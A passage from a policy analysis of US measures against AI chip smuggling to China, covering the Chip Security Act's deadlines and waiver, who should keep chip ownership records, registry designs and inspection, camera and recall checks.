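Rehman, who has no legal background, argues that these periods are far too long given how fast AI is developing, and suspects that industry lobbying lengthened them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers moved 280,000 chips into China in 2025. At that rate, they would move 140,000 during a six-month delay. This is an upper limit on the number smuggled because of the delay, since no set of checks would stop all smuggling on its first day.

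Commerce may also need some of the extra time. It has to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments, companies and outside experts. It also has to work out how to apply the rule in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad, because a rule that foreign data centres could not legally follow would not do much for enforcement. If Commerce uses all the time allowed for the proposed rule, it will have only 95 days to consider comments and issue the final one.

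Rehman notes that Commerce could act before the deadlines. It could also act after them, since under the amendment no requirement takes effect automatically if Commerce misses a deadline.

All versions of the bill tell Commerce to base the first rule on techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. If engineers develop a more secure timed signal in mid-2027, Commerce may have to leave it for the later review, even if it has not yet issued the first rule. The first bill would have made Commerce require any additional mechanisms it found appropriate in that review, but under the June amendment it "may" do so.

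### The waiver

Commerce could waive any of the Act's requirements if it determined, after consulting the same three departments, that three conditions held:

- the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness;
- they were inconsistent with US national security interests;
- Commerce's existing export-control powers had not dealt with the problems caused by a large enough supply of foreign chips outside the Act.

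The waiver seems to respond mainly to the worry that buyers would switch to untracked chips from another country. If Chinese chips became good and plentiful enough for data centres in Indonesia, for example, tracking American chips might reduce Nvidia's sales without denying China much.

Commerce would apparently have to establish all three conditions, because the amendment joins them with "and". It would also have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days in advance. The July 2025 draft required only seven days' notice, but it also required Commerce to first try extending US controls to more foreign-made chips through a foreign direct product rule. Neither version requires Congress to approve the waiver or sets a date for it to expire.

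### What the Act would not require

The June amendment states that it does not direct Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, such as a kill switch, which would let someone disable the chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop it from working outside a set area. The first bill had no such clause and would have required Commerce to study ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. The July 2025 draft deleted that study requirement.

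The amendment also does not direct Commerce to require any location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware, so timed signals would have to work with the parts that chips already contain. The July 2025 draft had a broader exclusion, for any "hardware-based" location mechanism. That exclusion might have ruled out a method that relied on a secret key already stored in the chip, which the June wording seems to allow.

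The Act would not require companies such as TSMC that only manufacture chips for others to add mechanisms, nor would it require this of exporters of chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres. It would also not cover most central processors and network switches.

The Act also does not direct Commerce to apply any requirement to chips inside the United States. This spares domestic data centres but leaves a route for smugglers. A front company could buy 300 chips for an office in Texas, where no one would have to make them checkable, and then secretly ship them to China. The export would be illegal, but the Act's checks might never begin. They would help only if the designer had built the same firmware into all its chips and someone used it to check those sold in the United States.

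The limits list things that the Act does not direct Commerce to do, but they do not forbid Commerce from doing them. If Commerce has the power to require a kill switch under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law BIS's rules are based on, this amendment does not appear to take that power away.

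## Deciding which owners are bound and reaching those abroad

Neither current law nor the Chip Security Act settles who would have to keep records, check the chips and report missing ones. The choice is difficult because several companies may share responsibility for one set of chips, and all of them may be outside the United States.

### Four companies, one set of chips

Suppose a finance company in Singapore buys 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips and leases them to a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur. The cloud company installs them in another firm's data centre in Johor and rents out the computing power to a drug developer in Jakarta.

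| Company | What it knows | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Finance company (the owner) | What it bought, and whether the lease payments arrive | Demand records and access, if the lease allows; sell the chips |
| Data centre firm (the host) | What enters and leaves the building | Admit inspectors; stop equipment from leaving |
| Cloud company | Which chips are running, and who rents them | Read out serial numbers; answer timed signals; remove chips |
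| Drug developer (the customer) | How much computing power it gets, and what for | Very little, since it never sees the hardware |

Suppose a manager at the cloud company secretly sells 200 of the chips to a smuggler. The finance company still receives its payments. The data centre's guards see a van leave with crates declared as faulty servers on a signed form. The drug developer notices nothing, because the cloud company has moved the developer's work to other chips. Only the cloud company can see that 200 chips have stopped responding, and the manager who sold them may be the person who reads its chip status reports.

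Someone who compared the finance company's purchase list with the guards' log and the cloud company's equipment data would have a good chance of finding the theft, but nobody is currently required to do so.

### Where to place the duty

The chip designer is the easiest company for BIS to reach. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studied chip registration before the 2024 US election, estimated that Nvidia and AMD together held more than 95 per cent of the market. It concluded that the government could register newly made chips by working with only two or three companies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a broader registry in which chip makers and their suppliers worldwide would report production and sales to an international body. Either scheme would produce a good list of existing chips, but Nvidia does not control the racks in Johor and may not know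 that the finance company exists.

The exporter knows the first buyer and has a licence or reputation to lose. The first version of the Chip Security Act therefore put the reporting duty on holders of export authorizations. Export Compliance Daily (2025) describes a milder proposal by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in which Nvidia and other exporters would give BIS detailed plans for checking customers, and BIS would periodically verify that they followed the plans. But an exporter has less influence once the customer has paid, and may have no right to enter the customer's premises.

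The owner can write whatever it needs into the lease, including access to the guards' log and a right to count the chips. An honest owner also wants to know if someone has stolen its chips. But an owner may know little about hardware, or may be smuggling the chips itself.

The site operator can count what is in the building and would find it hard to disappear, since a data centre needs land and a large power supply. But it may have no right to open its customers' cabinets, and it cannot tell whether a chip that left the building went to a repair shop or was diverted to China.

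The best arrangement is probably to make the owner answerable for the total number of chips and require other companies to supply the evidence. The designer would provide the original list of serial numbers, the host its log, and the cloud company would run the checks. BIS could then compare the owner's report with information from companies the owner does not control.

The June 2026 amendment from the U.S. House of Representatives would let Commerce build something like this and verify who owns a chip. But its list of people who may have to supply information does not include owners. The list covers those involved in activities such as design, sale, physical security and export. The host would probably fall under "physical security", but the finance company would be covered only if buying chips counts as being involved in their sale. Commerce could address this by naming owners in its rule,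 though a company that objected might challenge that reading of the amendment in court.

### Reaching an owner abroad

US export law still applies to goods after they leave the country, so the Singapore company is liable if it transfers its chips illegally. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign companies by itself, while criminal cases depend on the Justice Department securing an indictment and extradition. A fine is not much of a threat to a company with no American assets, which may have more to fear from losing access to American products.

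But liability for illegal transfers does not oblige a foreign owner to keep an inventory or count its chips, so BIS would need a new rule to require this. Convergence Analysis found no precedent for the United States enforcing a requirement to report transfers between two foreign organisations. It thought doing so would require a drastic expansion of the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to some goods made abroad, and that allies would resist. The Validated End User programme already collects reports from foreign data centres, but it covers only those that apply to join.

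Licence conditions avoid part of this problem, because the buyer has to accept them to get the chips. BIS can also get information from the buyer through the seller, as it does under the January 2026 rules for selling H200s to China. According to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement BIS introduced in November covers transactions "to or within" Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. If the cloud company handed the chips to a new Malaysian end user, BIS would usually have another chance to set conditions.

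A sale that changes only the owner, such as from the finance company to another financier, is a weak point because it appears not to need a new licence. BIS could close this gap with a condition that forbids any sale of the chips until the buyer accepts the same duties.

BIS can also make future purchases depend on accounting for past ones. This gives a cloud company that expects to order new chips every year or two good reason to comply, but not a smuggler who needs only one delivery. Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, points out that smugglers can set up a shell company online within hours or days for as little as a few thousand dollars, so they lose almost nothing if that company is banned from future orders.

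Sellers can extend the duties by contract. A server builder could require its distributor to keep records, permit checks and impose the same terms on the next buyer. Suppose the distributor does this, but its customer, a reseller in Bangkok, leaves the terms out when it sells the chips to the finance company, which is therefore not bound by them. The distributor has a claim against the reseller, but the server builder may have none against anyone, because the distributor kept its promise. Each further resale adds another company that can leave the terms out.

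Most of these methods fail when the owner is a shell company that has been dissolved. It cannot pay a fine or answer a letter, and its records may be gone. BIS would have to go back to the last seller it can find, or to the data centre that housed the chips. BIS could reduce the problem by requiring a parent company's guarantee before the sale, or by keeping the seller responsible until a known owner takes over the duties. Both would make sellers more careful about new customers, but would also hurt honest start-ups that have no parent company.

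Host governments can seize a company's books or search a warehouse, which BIS cannot do abroad. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends data-sharing agreements and joint investigations with authorities in the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Hong Kong. Hong Kong is an unpromising partner because US export rules treat it as part of China. Malaysia is a better prospect, but it might want something in return, and an agreement with Malaysia would not help once the chips reached a country with no such agreement.

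### Small holdings, trusted companies and old chips

A rule that covered every owner would burden universities with only a few dozen chips and create a lot of paperwork about them for BIS. A minimum number of chips would exempt these small owners, but smugglers can divide their orders to stay below it. If the duties began at 200 chips, a smuggler could set up 12 companies with 190 chips each and hold 2,280 chips without any duty to report.

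The AI Diffusion Rule included an exception that let companies in many countries each receive the equivalent of up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Burga put the value of an order that size at $42.5 million and proposed cutting the limit to 200 in places with a high risk of diversion. Smugglers would then need more shell companies, but at those prices they could easily afford to set them up. A threshold for ownership duties should therefore apply to the combined holdings of companies with the same parent or real owner, and perhaps of those at the same address. It should also be based on computing power rather than the number of chips, because otherwise the computing power allowed would grow with each new generation of chips.

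Exempting small sites could also let distributed training escape monitoring. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could train a large model together, so inspectors might need to monitor even fairly small data centres. They are concerned with governments trying to evade a treaty, whereas a rule against smuggling does not need to stop distributed training. Such a rule could reasonably exempt many small sites if it covered linked companies.

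The argument for exempting trusted companies is that a large American cloud provider has a lot to lose and probably already keeps a decent inventory. The June amendment reflects this by accepting attestations from American companies. But a company's nationality is a crude guide to its staff's honesty. Avellar and Grunewald cite the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server builder, one of them an executive, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China.

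Split ownership also limits who can use the exemption. Even if the finance company in the example were American, it could not honestly certify continuous control over the chips' operation and repair, as the amendment requires, because the cloud company operates and repairs them. An American company that owns and runs its own data centre could certify this. A sensible rule would be based on who controls the chips, and would treat a leased installation as untrusted unless every company with access to it qualified.

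Chips that companies have already bought pose a problem of fairness as well as reach, because their owners never agreed to be checked. BIS was lenient in a similar situation in May 2026. It confirmed that companies with Chinese parents still needed licences, but let data centres that might have received chips without a licence keep using them until further notice, Hogan Lovells reports. The concession was for "bona fide operators", a term BIS did not define (Holland & Knight, 2026).

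Requiring owners to count chips they already had when the rule took effect would be much milder than ordering them to switch those chips off. Exempting those chips would weaken checks on new ones. An owner that had sold 100 new H100s could present 100 exempt ones in their place, and an inspector who only counted chips would not notice. BIS could instead ask each owner for a single initial inventory of all its chips, and require regular checks only of those bought after the rule took effect.

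### Chips inside the United States

The June amendment does not direct Commerce to cover chips in the United States, so smugglers could still buy chips there and ship them abroad without BIS having a record of them.

The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, asked BIS to register large collections of advanced chips in the United States. It mainly wanted the government to know who could train powerful models, and it wanted stricter verification to follow. Identifying them would require information about the largest data centres, which are the least likely places for a smuggler to start. BIS would learn more about smuggling from sales to small and unfamiliar buyers.

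A middle course would be to require sellers to record the serial number and buyer of each chip sold domestically, but not require location checks. There is some precedent, since American companies already have to report transfers of certain defence articles. If a chip later turned up in Shenzhen, BIS would at least know which American company had bought it.

### Data that may not leave the country

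Some countries require companies to store certain data locally or restrict sending it abroad. How much these laws conflict with the duties depends on what BIS asks for. A serial number does not identify a person, so privacy law would seldom prevent an owner from reporting it. Customer lists, guards' logs and inspection videos are more sensitive because they can contain names and faces. Localization laws can also cover data about important infrastructure, even if it names no one.

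The amendment directs Commerce to be flexible where such laws require it. For example, the owner could keep the full record in Malaysia and let an approved auditor there compare it with the chips. The auditor would send BIS the serial numbers and the result, without customer names or floor plans. BIS could still notice if two owners claimed the same chip, but it would have to trust the auditor about the rest. No system for accrediting such auditors exists yet. If local law forbids even this, the owner cannot obey both governments, and BIS would have to negotiate an exception or refuse to license the sale.

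Timed signals raise fewer privacy problems. Burga argues that they locate a chip only to within tens to hundreds of miles and carry no private information. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that some critics still distrust them and compare them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US scheme to give the government a way into encrypted communications.

### Whether buyers would go elsewhere

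CSIS argue that tracking could make American chips look like instruments of US policy and drive customers to suppliers that seem more neutral, perhaps in Europe or Israel. They point out that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter, partly out of concern about American control of its software. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied installing. CSIS expect China to use even limited tracking as an argument for buying Chinese chips.

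These examples show that buyers care about foreign control, but they are weak evidence about chip sales. The F-35 customers also worried about cost, and CSIS names no European or Israeli chip that could replace Nvidia's. To avoid an annual count, a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur would have to accept much lower performance and perhaps rewrite its software. The objection would be stronger if Chinese chips improved and were available in large numbers. It also applies more to signals built into the chip than to ledgers and inspections, which buyers already accept for other expensive equipment.

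The main reply is that verification could let the United States sell chips more freely. Burga proposed letting buyers in riskier countries receive 200 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, or up to 1,700 if the chips had approved security features. Chip companies would have to prove that the features worked, which would spare BIS much of the testing. China and Russia would not qualify. Burga cites a 2016 BIS rule that exempted strongly encrypted data from normal export restrictions, after which the large American cloud companies adopted the encryption standard and advertised it.

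The limit was already 1,700 for everyone at the time of Burga's plan, so the plan would have favoured verified chips over unverified ones without loosening the rules. BIS has more to offer now that most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need a licence. It could, for example, waive the licence for an owner that had passed its checks for two years. Under the June amendment, Commerce would have to send Congress any recommendations it had for relaxing controls on chips with security mechanisms, but it would not have to relax the controls. Foreign buyers could therefore face the new duties as well as the old restrictions, the outcome most likely to send them to another supplier.

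## Keeping an ownership record for every chip

Most owners have no legal duty to keep an ownership record, and the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would not directly create that duty. In 2025 CNAS suggested that chip designers make owners keep "a running list of chips" and their buyers.

### What to record

There is no official template. The fields below combine those in published proposals with a few that an owner would need in practice. The examples are invented.

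| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip serial number | C-20417 | Distinguishes the chip from others of the same model |
| Board and server serial numbers | Board B-7731, server S-2553 | Show which machine the chip is in |
| Device identity key | The public half of a key stored in the chip | Lets a checker confirm the chip's identity electronically |
| Legal owner | A finance company in Singapore | Shows who must account for the chip |
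| Beneficial owner | The person who ultimately controls that company | Links companies that appear unrelated |
| End user | A cloud company in Kuala Lumpur | Shows who is allowed to use the chip |
| Site and rack | Johor, hall 2, rack 14 | Tells an inspector where to look |
| Authorization number | A licence number, or the exception the seller relied on | Shows which conditions apply |
| Events | Received 3 March, installed 9 March | Give the chip's history, with a document for each entry |

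The authorization number lets BIS add up the chips that companies have shipped under each licence. If a licence allows 500 chips and owners have recorded 700 under it, someone has used it to ship too many.

A serial number printed on a label is easy to copy, so CNAS's draft reporting rule calls for the most tamper-resistant identifier that an inspector can read on the device. An identity key is better still. The chip keeps the private half secret, and the record holds the matching public half. A checker sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the private half, and the checker uses the public half to confirm the signature. But Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the key and use it to make another device impersonate that chip. They propose identifying chips by small physical differences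 in the hardware instead. Their method recognised up to 100 per cent of chips, but only in small tests.

### Deliveries, moves and losses

The owner should add a dated entry whenever any of these fields changes. It should also correct mistakes with new entries, because an employee who can overwrite old ones can hide a theft.

When chips arrive, staff should scan them and compare the results with the seller's list. If they just copy the list into the ledger, they may record chips that never arrived. When they install the chips, they add each chip's server and rack to the ledger and check that its key works. Weeks may pass between arrival and installation, and Avellar and Grunewald note that timed signals reveal little about chips in transit or storage. Until the chips are installed, the ledger and the shipping documents may be the only evidence of where they are.

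A move needs one entry when the chips leave and another when they arrive. If 64 chips leave Johor and 56 reach Penang, the other eight stay listed as "in transit" until someone explains what happened to them.

If an owner cannot find a chip, it should keep the chip in its records and mark it as missing. Deleting the entry would make the records match the remaining chips even after a theft.

### Why a sale needs two entries

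Suppose an owner smuggles 512 chips to China and records them as sold to a company in Jakarta. If only the seller has to report the sale, this false entry is enough to account for the chips. CNAS's draft has this weakness because it requires the previous owner to report the sale but does not require the new owner to confirm it.

A safer rule would leave the chips in the seller's name until the buyer confirmed the serial numbers, date and destination. If the seller listed 512 chips and the buyer received 500, the seller would remain responsible for the other 12 until they resolved the difference. Distributors often pass on servers without unpacking them, so they could confirm the numbers on the sealed boxes, and the company that opens the boxes could scan the contents.

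Two companies can still collude. The smuggler could set up the Jakarta company itself and use it to confirm a delivery that never happened. However, that company would have to produce 512 chips at its next check, and its beneficial owner would be listed in the record. The smuggler would gain some time but would need another fake buyer, or an excuse, before the check.

### How repairs separate chips from servers

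An AI server often contains eight chips, each mounted on its own board. The chips, boards and server can all have different serial numbers, and repairs can separate them in several ways:

- A technician replaces a faulty chip and its board, so the server keeps its number but contains a different chip.
- The server builder takes back a broken server and returns the working chips in a new one.
- A workshop moves a working chip to a new board, so the chip's key no longer matches the board number in the ledger.

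An owner that tracked only servers would miss the first kind of change, and one that tracked only boards could mistake the third for a new chip. The ledger should therefore list chips, boards and servers separately and give the dates when each chip was in a particular board and server.

These repairs are common enough to matter. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) estimated that about 5 per cent of Nvidia's A100 chips fail each year in heavy use. Nvidia's specification implied a rate below 1 per cent, but CNAS multiplied it by about five because an older model in the Titan supercomputer had failed that much more often than its specification implied. The estimate is rough and the A100 is now old, but if the rate is about right, an owner of 4,600 chips replaces around 230 a year.

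A dishonest employee could report a working chip as broken and sell it instead of returning it to the manufacturer. The best protection is a receipt from the manufacturer showing the serial number of the returned chip. If the manufacturer sends a replacement first, the owner briefly has both chips, and the ledger should show the old one as awaiting return.

### Proving that a chip has been destroyed

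Scrapping is the easiest false explanation for a chip's absence, since nobody expects to see the chip again. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose verified decommissioning for any chip that its owner declares broken or obsolete, as governments do for chemical and nuclear materials. They do not set out a procedure for chips, but a workable one might have four steps:

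1. The owner tells BIS or an approved auditor which chips it plans to scrap and why.
2. A recycler that the owner does not control checks the serial numbers and, if the chips still work, their keys.
3. The recycler destroys the silicon itself, because someone could mount a surviving chip on another board.
4. The recycler signs a certificate that lists each chip, and keeps photographs from before and after.

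A recycler cannot use a chip's key to verify its identity if the chip is completely dead. An owner could put a good chip's label on a dead one, have the recycler destroy the dead chip, and sell the good one. So the recycler should also check the markings on the chip package, which are harder to replace than a label on the board.

Sending a witness to watch the destruction of every broken chip would be expensive. Owners could instead store broken chips and destroy them together a few times a year. BIS could send witnesses only for large batches and for chips that still work, since it is suspicious for an owner to destroy chips it could legally sell.

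### A worked example

The following invented ledger covers one month at a cloud company that starts with 4,096 chips in 512 servers. The company buys 128 new servers, sells 64 old ones and loses one to a water leak. Another 20 chips fail, which is about what CNAS's 5 per cent estimate implies for one month.

| Event | Change | Chips on the books | Supporting documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | | 4,096 | Last month's ledger and the most recent count |
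| New chips received | +1,024 | 5,120 | Seller's list of serial numbers, freight documents, scan on arrival |
| Old chips sold | −512 | 4,608 | Contract, payment, buyer's confirmation |
| Failed chips returned | −20 | 4,588 | Manufacturer's receipt |
| Replacements received | +20 | 4,608 | Manufacturer's list of replacements, scan on arrival |
| Water-damaged chips scrapped | −8 | 4,600 | Incident report, recycler's certificate |

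The company should therefore have 4,600 chips at the end of the month, the figure to compare with its next count.

Most false entries would conflict with a document from another company. If a warehouse manager stole 24 of the new chips and recorded a delivery of only 1,000, the ledger would match the racks, but the seller's list would contain 24 serial numbers that no owner had recorded. If the manager instead claimed that 44 chips had failed, the manufacturer would have receipts for only 20. To claim falsely that the company had scrapped 32 chips, the manager would need a forged certificate or a dishonest recycler.

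A correct total can hide errors in the ledger. If the company forgot to record the repairs, its ledger would still show 4,600 chips, because 20 left and 20 arrived. But it would list 20 chips that were back with the manufacturer and omit 20 that were in the racks. That mistake is harmless here, but the total would also stay the same if someone had sold 20 good chips and replaced them with others, and only the serial numbers or keys would reveal the swap.

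The opening figure is the hardest to check from paperwork. If the company had secretly sold 96 chips before it started the ledger, its old invoices would still show 4,096, and every later total would be 96 too high. The company should therefore start with a physical count, preferably one that an outsider watches.

### Four ways to combine the records

Each owner's ledger covers only its own chips, so someone has to combine the records in a chip registry to notice that two companies claim the same chip or that a buyer never confirmed a sale. None of the four main proposals for such a registry is in force.

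*AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) proposed a BIS registry of AI chips. Anyone who exports or reexports AI chips, or transfers them within a country, would send BIS the chips' serial numbers and models, the end user and the intended site. BIS staff would enter these in a database or spreadsheet. The proposal resembles a reporting rule for high-performance computers that BIS introduced in 1996 and no longer uses. Less than a month later, CNAS published a version that also required owners to report when they resold, destroyed or lost chips. BIS would collect the data through a licence that it would normally grant, and could pick chips from the registry at random to inspect.

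CNAS's simpler 2025 proposal would require an owner to tell BIS if it moved or sold more than 100 controlled items in any three-month period and the transaction involved a foreign place or company. By the end of the following month, the owner would email BIS a spreadsheet with the serial numbers, the dates, the new owner and the operator of the new site. The proposal includes draft text for a new section 743.7 of the EAR, modelled on a reporting rule for thermal imaging cameras. CNAS argues that BIS could implement the rule with its existing powers and budget.

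Nvidia and the few other AI chip designers could each keep a list of their own chips and update it after every sale. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended making a single entity responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however often the chip changes hands. That entity could be the designer, BIS or a trusted third party.

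*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes giving the registry to an independent international organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or Intelsat, the satellite organisation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting with the United States and its allies, whose chip makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of a chip from the factory until its destruction.

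### Which chips each design would miss

The 2025 notice has the most detailed text, but it counts "items" under ECCN 4A090, the export classification that covers servers and other equipment containing AI chips. If a server counts as one item, an owner could move 100 servers containing 800 chips every three months, or 3,200 chips a year, without telling BIS. A limit based on chips or computing power would avoid this.

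The draft also excludes leases from its definition of an ownership change. If an owner leased 2,000 chips to a new user in the same building, it would not have to send a notice, although the change of end user might need a licence. The spreadsheet has a column for chips the owner has declared lost, but the draft does not clearly require the owner to report a loss when nothing else has changed. The 2023 version was better on this point.

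BIS may also lack some of the powers that CNAS's draft would need, because its authority over sales that change only the owner and over transfers between foreign companies is legally uncertain. BIS could avoid much of this dispute by making the notice a licence condition, but it would then be notified only about chips that needed a licence.

A chip designer would see many warranty repairs but might never hear about a private sale between two foreign companies. It also has less reason than BIS to look hard for missing chips, because it earns money from a sale even when the buyer is a smuggler. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers for location checks to avoid conflicts of interest, and the same reasoning applies to the ownership record.

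An international body could cover chips from every participating country and might be easier for Malaysian or Indonesian owners to trust than BIS. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that AI chips are more practical to track than many goods because fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023. Scher and Thiergart think a registry of owners and locations would be feasible in less than a year. That seems plausible for the software, but governments seem unlikely to agree that quickly on who runs the registry and what happens to companies that refuse to report.

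### What a registry would cost

Large sellers already track their products with software, so Grunewald and Aird expect reporting to take about one full-time employee per exporting company. CNAS expects small distributors to track chips by hand because they sell few of them. Neither estimate includes an owner's work scanning chips, recording repairs and arranging disposal. That work could be considerable for a company with poor inventory records.

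A registry need not cost BIS much either. In 2023 CNAS estimated that a pilot might cost less than $1 million, mostly to set up the registry. A full programme would cost $10–12 million a year, mostly for staff to inspect chips. Grunewald and Aird warn that without inspections and penalties, companies might leave out sales or send false data, so BIS might not be able to trust a registry alone.

BIS's technology, which Avellar and Grunewald described as outdated in July 2026, may be a bigger problem than its budget. A simple web form that rejected impossible serial numbers and had the buyer confirm each sale would be a better investment than emailed spreadsheets. Spreadsheets would suit BIS's current technology, but they are prone to typing errors, and staff would have to match thousands of buyers and sellers by hand.

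### Keeping the registry secret

Some companies will object to central monitoring of their hardware. Grunewald and Aird reply that nearly all controlled chips belong to large companies, not individuals, and that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already requires annual reports on some devices that contain radioactive material. This reply addresses concerns about privacy better than concerns about commercial secrecy, because a rival could use the registry to work out how much computing power a company had and when it was expanding.

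Criminals would also want a copy of the registry, because it would show which warehouses held the chips. At $40,000 each, the price CNAS used in its 2023 budget, a million chips are worth $40 billion. Smugglers could also use the registry to find owners with old chips to sell. An intruder who could change entries might do even more damage by giving smuggled chips a false record of legal ownership. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a proposal to record chips on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter unnoticed. That would protect existing entries from tampering, including any that were false when they were recorded.

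The simplest protection is for BIS to collect less data. BIS needs the serial number, key, owner, end user, site and authorization number to compare records. It does not routinely need rack numbers, prices or the names of an owner's customers. Owners could keep those details and produce them in an investigation. BIS could also store site addresses separately from the list of chips, so that a thief would have to break into two systems.

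In the best of these designs, BIS or a certified third party would probably keep a short central record, designers would supply the list of new and repaired chips, and owners would keep the full ledgers. BIS could start with the 2025 notice if the notice were changed to count chips instead of items, require buyers to confirm sales, and include losses and disposals.

### Chips sold before the registry began

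Any registry will start with gaps, because some owners will have lost old invoices and others will have bought chips from brokers that no longer exist. These gaps matter because old chips remain useful to someone who wants to hide computing power. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that developers can increasingly combine different kinds of hardware in one training run, so they could supplement registered chips with older, unregistered ones.

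BIS could ask chip designers for the serial number of every controlled chip they have sold and compare these with the owners' initial inventories. Chips that no owner had claimed would include smuggled ones, as well as ones that owners had scrapped, forgotten or declined to report. A list of the unclaimed chips would show which sellers had handled unusually many of them, but it would not prove that any particular chip was in China.

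Owners should be able to enter "source unknown" for an old chip without an automatic penalty, or some will invent a source. A smuggler could abuse this to register illegally obtained chips, so BIS should require a check of the chips themselves and limit the exemption to a few months.

The gap in the records will shrink as companies replace old hardware, but it grows with every year that BIS waits to start a registry. CNAS put the stock of exported controlled chips at about 1 million in 2023 and planned its inspection programme for as many as 70 million. If the stock reached 70 million, a registry started at 35 million would have to reconstruct the history of half the chips, compared with very few if it had started at 1 million.

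## Checking chips by inspection, video and recall

An owner's ledger shows where its chips should be, but someone still has to check the racks to confirm they are there. Few owners outside the Validated End User programme have to allow such inspections today, though BIS makes end-use checks on some of them. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a March 2026 proposal by Grunewald and Onni Aarne, puts these checks at about 1,500 a year for all controlled goods, with one officer covering all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined BIS's work on China and Hong Kong and found, according to Salehi's *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (2026), that BIS did not consistently verify where controlled exports to China ended up.

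Avellar and Grunewald describe five physical checks that BIS could introduce within about a year. They rate each check on their own judgement of how easily smugglers could evade it, not on tests, and they compare costs only roughly.

| Method | Who carries it out | What it can establish | Cost | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | BIS, an auditor or the exporter | The paperwork agrees from factory to data centre | Low, since software can do much of it | Low |
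| On-site inspection | BIS or an auditor | The chips are in the racks that day | High, mainly staff and travel | High |
| Fixed cameras | BIS or an auditor, from a distance | Nobody has visibly removed equipment | Equipment at every site, then little | Medium |
| Directed video walkthrough | An auditor or BIS gives instructions and the owner's staff carry the camera | Selected chips are on site that day | Lower than a visit | Medium |
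| Short-notice recall | BIS or an auditor picks the chips and a US office examines them | Selected chips were within a day or two's reach | Shipping, plus trained staff and secure storage | High |

### Following the documents

To trace documents, an auditor picks a random sample of chips and follows each one from the manufacturer to the data centre. The auditor compares the export licence with the invoice, the purchase order and the buyer's statement of who will use the chips. The auditor then checks whether the goods moved as declared, using the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading (the carrier's description of the cargo) and the receiving report at the destination.

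Tracing would catch a seller that had a licence for Malaysia but shipped to Hong Kong, but not a buyer that signed for the chips in Kuala Lumpur and later sent them elsewhere. Documents are also easy to forge, and auditors have no automatic right to see foreign resellers' books. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think tracing is mainly useful for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries do not sell directly to forbidden customers.

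### Visiting the data centre

Before a visit, the owner sends the inspectors its licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and its delivery logs. It also names the employees who will guide the visit, so that the inspectors can check those employees' credentials at the door. On site, the inspectors count the chips, read the serial numbers of a random sample and compare both with the records. They photograph what they find and report any discrepancies to BIS.

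Besides reading labels, inspectors should look for signs that someone has replaced them and check that the equipment works, because prosecutors allege that smugglers have already shown inspectors replica servers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a quick screen, then verifying the identity of some of the chips with their built-in keys. The second check takes longer, but swapping labels cannot defeat it.

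A visit can be useful even without a good ownership record. If sellers have shipped about 5,000 chips to an address and inspectors find a small office with an ordinary power supply, they can tell that something is wrong without checking serial numbers.

The main weakness of inspections is that inspectors see only the places they know about. In Iraq, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on inspecting particular facilities and failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme. An inspector who finds all 2,000 declared chips in Johor learns nothing about another 500 that the owner never declared. Visits also take a lot of staff time, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for risky exports and for cases where another check has raised suspicion.

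### Cameras and walkthroughs

Inspectors can avoid some travel by using remote cameras. The IAEA monitors nuclear material with fixed cameras in tamper-indicating containers, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. In a data centre, each camera would hold a cryptographic certificate proving which device had sent the pictures. Each camera would also be in view of another, which would record anyone who covered it.

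A smuggler might still replace the live feed with an AI-generated fake. Avellar and Grunewald suggest adding laser scanners that detect movement around the equipment, since an intruder would then have to fool two systems at once. Cameras that meet the IAEA's standard are not on sale. Avellar and Grunewald found a commercial model with certificates but could not confirm that it also records its location and the time in the video.

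Even genuine footage may be hard to interpret. Technicians often open servers and remove parts, and video doesn't show whether a removed chip is going to the manufacturer or to a smuggler. The footage is most useful when an auditor can compare it with the repair entries in the ledger.

In a directed walkthrough, an employee carries the camera and an auditor decides where it goes. The auditor might ask the employee to open the third server in rack 14, then pick two chips and ask to see their serial numbers. The employee can help prove that the video is live by holding up a code that the auditor has just supplied. An unbroken shot from the street to the rack would make it harder to film in a different building.

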